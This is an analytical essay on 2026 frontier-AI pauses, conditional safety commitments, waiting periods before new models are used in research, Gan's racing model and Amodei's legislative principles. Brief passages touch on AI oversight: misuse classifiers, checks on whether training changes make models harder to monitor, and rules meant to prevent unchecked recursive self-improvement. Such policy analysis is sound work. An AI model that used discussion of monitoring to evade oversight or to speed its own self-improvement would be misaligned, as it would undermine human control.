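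In a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei describes a separate pause on the general release of new frontier models, which will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. He gives no end date. Anthropic also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing, and it now waits two weeks before using a new model to help with research on its successors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reports the release pause and quotes Amodei calling the delays "costly".

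Both of Anthropic's main rivals released new models within two weeks of the announcement. OpenAI released its flagship on 17 November, and Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents. That partisan page is the only source for the count of four, but the rankings confirm that Gemini 4 Carbon was out and performing very well.

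Anthropic released its newest flagship on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei disclosed the release hold, so unless the hold exempts some models, it had lasted at most three weeks by then. A leading model typically lasts about seven weeks, so Anthropic would not need a replacement until the end of December. Sales could hold up longer, because Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, and its November flagship will be under that age until May 2027. Anthropic seems to have paused when it stood to lose unusually little revenue. That was sensible, but a developer whose newest model is already losing customers would lose more revenue from the same hold.

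The pretraining delay can't have hurt Anthropic's competitive position yet. Further training and testing come after pretraining, so customers won't notice the delay until the finished model is due, some time in 2027.

The larger loss may turn out to be staff for model development. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety and security work indefinitely, and Nolan reports that it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. If they stay after January, fewer people will be working on new models long after the six weeks are over. There is plenty of safety and security work for them to do. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has repaired over 18,000 security problems it discovered in its own systems and has set up restricted computing clusters that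 make its most sensitive models harder to steal. It is also checking whether major changes to its training methods would make models harder to monitor before it adopts them.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement to close at $106.45, WPXI reports. Scripps News puts the company's market value at around $1.3 trillion, so the rise was worth roughly $200 billion. Even a small fall would have been far larger than the $200 million temporary cost of a short pause in the invented example.

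The rise in Anthropic's share price is some evidence against the claim that investors will abandon any developer that slows down, but it doesn't show that investors like pauses. Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month in its prospectus, so much of the news was old. Amodei was also asking Congress for rules that would slow his rivals, which investors might welcome for commercial reasons. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, though the company hadn't confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown. The share price was also volatile: the company had been worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 11 days before.

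Anthropic's six-week delay could set it back much further if AI is starting to speed up its own development. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker. If he is right and the effect is strong, Google could gain much more from the delay than OpenAI's rivals gained from its 11-day pause. An employee's remarks about early signs are weak evidence for that, but Amodei takes the possibility seriously enough to want a legal limit on self-improvement.

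Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Engineers can tell fairly clearly when a computing cluster is secure, but they will find it much harder to tell when the next model's alignment is good enough for training to begin. By January, Anthropic's November flagship will be two months old.

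## Rules that depend on being ahead and rules that bind everyone

Developers chose to make the pauses of 2026 themselves, except when a government order took Claude Fable 5 offline. They have also published rules for what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Some of these rules are now conditional commitments, which a developer will keep or drop depending on how careful its rivals are, how far behind they are, or some other fact about them. A common rule is a limit that binds every competing developer at once.

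### Promises with a condition about rivals

The first safety promises depended only on a company's own models. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) called them if-then commitments, meaning that a company must have certain protections if its model can do something dangerous. He defended them as rough first versions that companies would test and revise, much as they do with products. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes an early example, Anthropic's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up.

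According to Rodriguez, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework in 2025 that allows it to loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident, so the clause may change.

Anthropic followed in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which lists measures the whole industry should take but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic promises to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It kept this arrangement in version 3.4, which took effect in July. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would also no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

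OpenAI's requirements apply until it learns of a careless rival, while Anthropic's stricter measures apply only once it is confident that its rivals are careful. Developers usually know little about each other's testing, which keeps OpenAI's safeguards in force but stops Anthropic's extra ones from taking effect. OpenAI's condition is easy to trigger, though, because one careless release is enough. If ten rivals each had an independent 10% chance of making such a release in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 65%.

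Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a careful developer pausing alone would fall behind careless ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could force it to adopt very costly protections or even pause. Any promise has this flaw if whoever makes it also decides when it applies.

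The flaw remains. In version 3.0, the threshold for automated AI research was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 3.4 has two tests. The first is whether Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is whether AI progress has doubled compared with the pace expected without much help from AI, plausibly because of automated research. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier seems close to the second test. But the comparison isn't exact, because METR measured well-specified tasks and compared against a period when AI was already helping. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has met the test.

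Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expected people to be upset about the move away from hard commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key promises if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter replied that the earlier text clearly read as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. The commenter is right about what readers could expect, because Anthropic previously had to rewrite its policy in public before it could carry on without the promised protections, and now it can carry on without them and still comply with the policy.

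### How often a developer would be far enough ahead

A promise to pause only with a significant lead has little effect if developers rarely have one. On Epoch AI's index, nine stretches in first place ended between April 2024 and 3 September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra took the lead. The table gives the share of days in those stretches on which the leader had at least 30, 90 or 180 days left before a rival passed it.

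| Lead required | All leaders | Anthropic's days in first place |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 72% | 57% |
| 90 days | 35% | 0% |
| 180 days | 5% | 0% |

Only OpenAI ever had 90 days left. These figures are generous, because they include time that OpenAI gained by releasing further models, which it might not have done during a pause. They also rely on hindsight, since a company deciding whether to pause doesn't know when its rival's next model will arrive.

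A company may have a longer lead in private than in public. By Amodei's account, Anthropic had one with Claude Mythos. So the condition could sometimes hold for Anthropic, but outsiders wouldn't know when.

A rule that depends on being ahead can bind at most one developer at a time. If all five American frontier companies adopted it, at least four would always be free to continue, including any that had fallen behind and wanted to hurry. Pausing would also use up the lead that justified it. A developer 90 days ahead that insisted on staying 30 days ahead could pause for at most 60 days if its rivals kept going.

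Rules that depend on rivals' behaviour can cover every developer, but they don't ensure that any developer acts. If each will tighten its safeguards only once it is confident that the others have, they could all tighten them or all wait without breaking a promise. Anthropic earlier pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge that "never has to be kept", arguing that some rival will always refuse. That is too cynical about pledges in general, since a company that states its terms gives others something to accept. But somebody still has to bring the companies together and check what they do. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers.

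### How a waiting period works

A waiting period is simpler to follow than a promise that depends on what rivals do. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. During that time, staff can use the model for safety and security work if the company judges it safe for internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

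Amodei wants a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days for frontier models with a large gain in capability, which a government agency could extend. He aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would slow the chain of models improving models and give people time to study each one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

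The delay is shorter than the waiting period, because researchers can keep working with the old model. Suppose the next model needs G days of research at the old model's speed, and the new model makes research s times as fast. If researchers must wait W days to use the new model, the research takes G/s + W(1 − 1/s) days, provided they don't finish it with the old model first. The table uses an invented G of 180 days. Its last column shows the maximum number of times a year a new model could help build a better one, however fast the research became.

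| Waiting period | Research time if the new model doubles the speed | Research time if it raises the speed tenfold | Most steps in the chain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days | No limit |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days | 4 |

A waiting period is therefore useful as a safety rule because it slows development little while AI adds little to research, and much more once AI does most of the research. Anthropic's 14-day wait would hardly slow the company at present, but it would rule out a new and better generation of models every few days.

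The rule would be easier to evade than it appears in the table. A developer could make several improvements, each too small to trigger the waiting period, or use nearly finished versions of a model if the rule covered only finished ones. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone draws the line between capability research, which has to wait, and safety research, which doesn't. Many methods serve both purposes. Someone with access to the company's internal systems would have to check compliance, and Amodei proposes evaluators with access much like an employee's.

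Waiting periods are only one of Amodei's five principles for legislation. The others are:

- risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release;
- tests and audits by the government or bodies it approves;
- embedded evaluators;
- safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities, with power for the authorities to stop training or release if a developer doesn't meet them.

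Rodriguez calls rules of the last kind checkpoints and contrasts them with speed limits. A checkpoint stops a developer only until it shows that its model is safe, but this is only as reliable as the safety tests, and she doesn't think those are good enough. A speed limit can work without anyone judging whether each model is safe, but it may delay a harmless model as long as a dangerous one.

### Delay costs less when everyone delays

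If Anthropic's new model doubled the company's research speed, a 14-day wait would delay the next model by seven days, or about 0.3 points on Epoch AI's index at the frontier's recent pace. After four generations with the same wait, Anthropic would be 1.1 points behind where it would have been without the waits, more than the gap between the best Anthropic and OpenAI models at the start of September 2026. If OpenAI waited too, neither company would gain on the other.

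A common rule would still delay the money all the developers earn from their new models. In the earlier formula for the cost of a pause, it removes most of the lost time in first place and most of the risk of forfeiting a lasting advantage, at least among the companies it binds. The remaining cost is slower growth for all of them. In Fudenberg and Koh's running example, a developer that slows down alone gives up twice as much profit growth as one that slows down together with its rival.

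Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much difference a common rule would make. Gan's mathematical model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose a constant share of their computing power to devote to capability research. A faster developer is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one of them destroys everything all three have at stake.

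Speed is dangerous because safety knowledge takes time to develop. A slower developer reaches each level of capability knowing more about how to control it, but also spends longer using a dangerous model at that level. Gan defines the value of a month as the fall in total hazard from one more month of delay. Hazard adds up over time, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H) when the total is H.

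A racing developer slows down by another month only if the value of a month is at least

N·r + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers and r is the monthly rate at which they discount later rewards. κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three developers, an r of 0.25%, a κ of 0.075 and a π of one half, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. Under a common rule the hurdle is r, or 0.25%, because delaying everyone by a month leaves the odds of winning unchanged and the developers take the whole danger into account.

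| Situation in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three race, but a head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
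| Common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took two of the scenario's inputs, the 75% and the 18 months, from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* and didn't estimate either himself. The table therefore shows how much a common rule would help if a race had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and isn't evidence that the chance is that high.

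The unlimited common rule is also close to a ban on capability research, which would get 0.06% of computing power for almost six years. No legislature is likely to pass that. The version with a 12-month limit is more realistic, and it still cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Developers in Gan's model race because they want to win the prize and because each counts only its own third of the danger its speed creates. Gan separates the effects of these two reasons by removing one at a time.

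Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each developer is first made to count all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the last 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap. The order matters because a developer that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including its better odds of winning.

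The contest matters less when the danger is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when he removes it second, an average of 44%. If the chance is below about 12%, his account of the race no longer holds, because developers would spend at least half their computing power on research even without a contest. In the surveys he cites, AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%. The survey questions were broader, so the figure for a full-speed race should be higher, but these low estimates still seriously limit how far his results can be used to blame the contest.

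Gan's reasoning is also somewhat circular. He assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. He acknowledges that the contest plays a large role partly because of that choice. The direction of the effect seems more trustworthy than the percentages.

The row in which a head start matters half as much is the closest to a race with transient leads, where customers can switch to a later model. In that row, developers slow down a good deal even without a rule, which supports the view that short-lived leads weaken the incentive to race. But even when a head start has its full effect, the contest is far from winner-take-all, since a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by only 2.5.

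A developer that pauses alone can lose a lot even if the pause only slightly lowers its odds of winning. By Gan's formula, a developer that finishes six weeks after two level rivals has a 31.1% chance of winning the prize instead of 33.3%. That drop of 2.2 percentage points is more than five times the 0.4% used in the earlier invented example, where a 0.4% chance of forfeiting a lasting advantage was enough to match the whole temporary loss from a pause.

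One careful developer also does much less for safety than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to the common rule's level, its rivals slow from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. If the rivals hadn't slowed, the chance would still have fallen to about 61%, so their slowing accounts for only about four points of the improvement.

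### Why more developers can mean a faster race

The number of developers makes a large difference in Gan's results. Two racing developers spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five spend 95%, the most he allows, and face an 81% chance. These figures aren't a forecast for the five American frontier companies, because Gan's developers earn nothing from customers during the race and so, unlike real companies, have no reason to keep serving them.

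The result also depends on how danger grows with the number of developers. Gan's main version assumes that adding a developer doesn't change the industry's total danger if they all work at the same speed. If each developer adds a fixed amount of danger, each may race less hard as others join, but the total chance of catastrophe still rises in every case he calculated.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same industry resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of disaster rises.

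When the number of firms passes a certain point, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. A firm that quits is still exposed to a disaster caused by another firm, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda puts it in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a small industry.

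Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about one firm acting alone. If a firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, when one developer holds back slightly, the others slow down if the prize is large enough compared with what they would have anyway, and speed up if it is smaller. In his main example, the prize is exactly at the threshold, so they don't react to a small change at all.

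Both papers assume that the race ends, so they apply to a contest over temporary leads only if developers expect some later lead to be decisive. They also favour fewer competitors, an outcome that many critics of AI regulation fear it would cause.

### An accord on audits that leaves speed alone

On 29 September 2026, the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to have four layers of oversight:

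- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of its board.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It also doesn't cover how fast the companies may develop AI, so each gains as much from speeding up as before. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race.

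It might still make the race safer by increasing safety work. To put a limit on that effect, Gan raises every developer's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, even though developers shift more of their remaining computing power to capability research in response. Adding a common rule on speed lowers the chance to 4%. If audits instead made each hour of safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel about a quarter to a third of the benefit.

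Gan's argument is convincing about pace, but pace is only part of the worry about safety margins. The compression argument is that developers skip tests because their rivals might. If all the main American developers submitted to outside audits, a company that tested thoroughly would lose less ground to the others. The accord could also help with conditional commitments, because an auditor's findings are the kind of evidence Anthropic would need before relying on its rivals to be careful. But the companies don't have to publish the audit results, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

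The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which Gan notes may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to slow down could raise more, since it would limit what competitors sell and when. According to The Indian Express, Amodei described some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" without government support. The companies acknowledge in their text that Congress might turn the four layers into law. That would make the audits compulsory but would not limit any company's pace.

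### Who would write the rules

Large companies often benefit from rules they helped write. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, a Tom's Hardware article, quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group. He accepts that many AI safety concerns are sincere but warns against letting the companies "form a safety cartel". In the same article, the AI governance researcher Kristy Loke calls the timing of the companies' appeals suspicious, because cheap Chinese open-weight models were undercutting them. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to Amodei's plan on similar grounds. He argues that rules for companies that can afford large legal teams let those companies shut out newcomers.

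There is evidence that AI companies have unequal access to policymakers. In August 2026 the White House invited the largest AI companies to discuss how it would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports complaints from companies that were not invited.

Commercial motives don't make a rule bad, however. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that a selfish firm might sincerely want limits on its whole industry because it would like to be more careful but would lose ground to rivals that weren't. A rule's details matter more than the motive behind it. Amodei's principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier, for which an auditor costs little compared with the billions of dollars they need for chips. A waiting period that covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own does, would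 hold back the leader and let followers catch up, while one that covered everyone equally would tend to keep companies in their current order, which favors the leader. Restrictions on Chinese rivals' access to chips help American companies most directly, so they deserve the most suspicion of being commercially motivated.

Le Pogam also objects that the regulator becomes a single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about the officials who could shut it down. Those officials could certainly make mistakes. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that early rules for poorly understood risks could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. Rodriguez points out, for instance, that a limit on computing power loses its effect as developers learn to do more with the same chips.

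Amodei's plan deals better with rules that are too weak than with rules that are too strict. States could go further than federal law, and companies that followed the law would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly supports both provisions. Neither would help a company that an agency had needlessly stopped, or the customers waiting for its product. Amodei would, however, require the authorities to follow clear procedures before blocking a model. A fixed waiting period also gives officials fewer decisions to get wrong than a checkpoint does, although they would still decide which models it covered and whether to extend it.

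### Developers abroad

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that countries may hesitate to slow their own companies if they think others won't do the same. The waiting-period example gives a rough idea of how quickly American companies would lose their lead. Suppose each new model doubles research speed, every generation takes 90 days without a rule, and Chinese developers are six months behind but move at the same speed. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay American companies by 30 to 45 days per generation. Chinese developers would catch up after four to six generations, or 18 months to two years.

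If each new model instead made research ten times as fast, the same lead would be gone in about seven or eight months. The rule would use up the lead fastest in the situation Amodei designed it for. The lead would last longer than these estimates if Chinese developers make much of their progress by copying American models, since slower leaders would leave them less to copy.

Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back, chiefly by restricting chips, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. They are probably right for the next year about a rule that delays each generation by a month or so, but the example suggests they would not be right for long if AI took over most of the research. The AI Futures Project prefers an international agreement but thinks it may still make sense to start with domestic rules. Chinese companies also show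 some concern for safety. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has set up a team to study the risks of more capable AI, according to Tom's Hardware.
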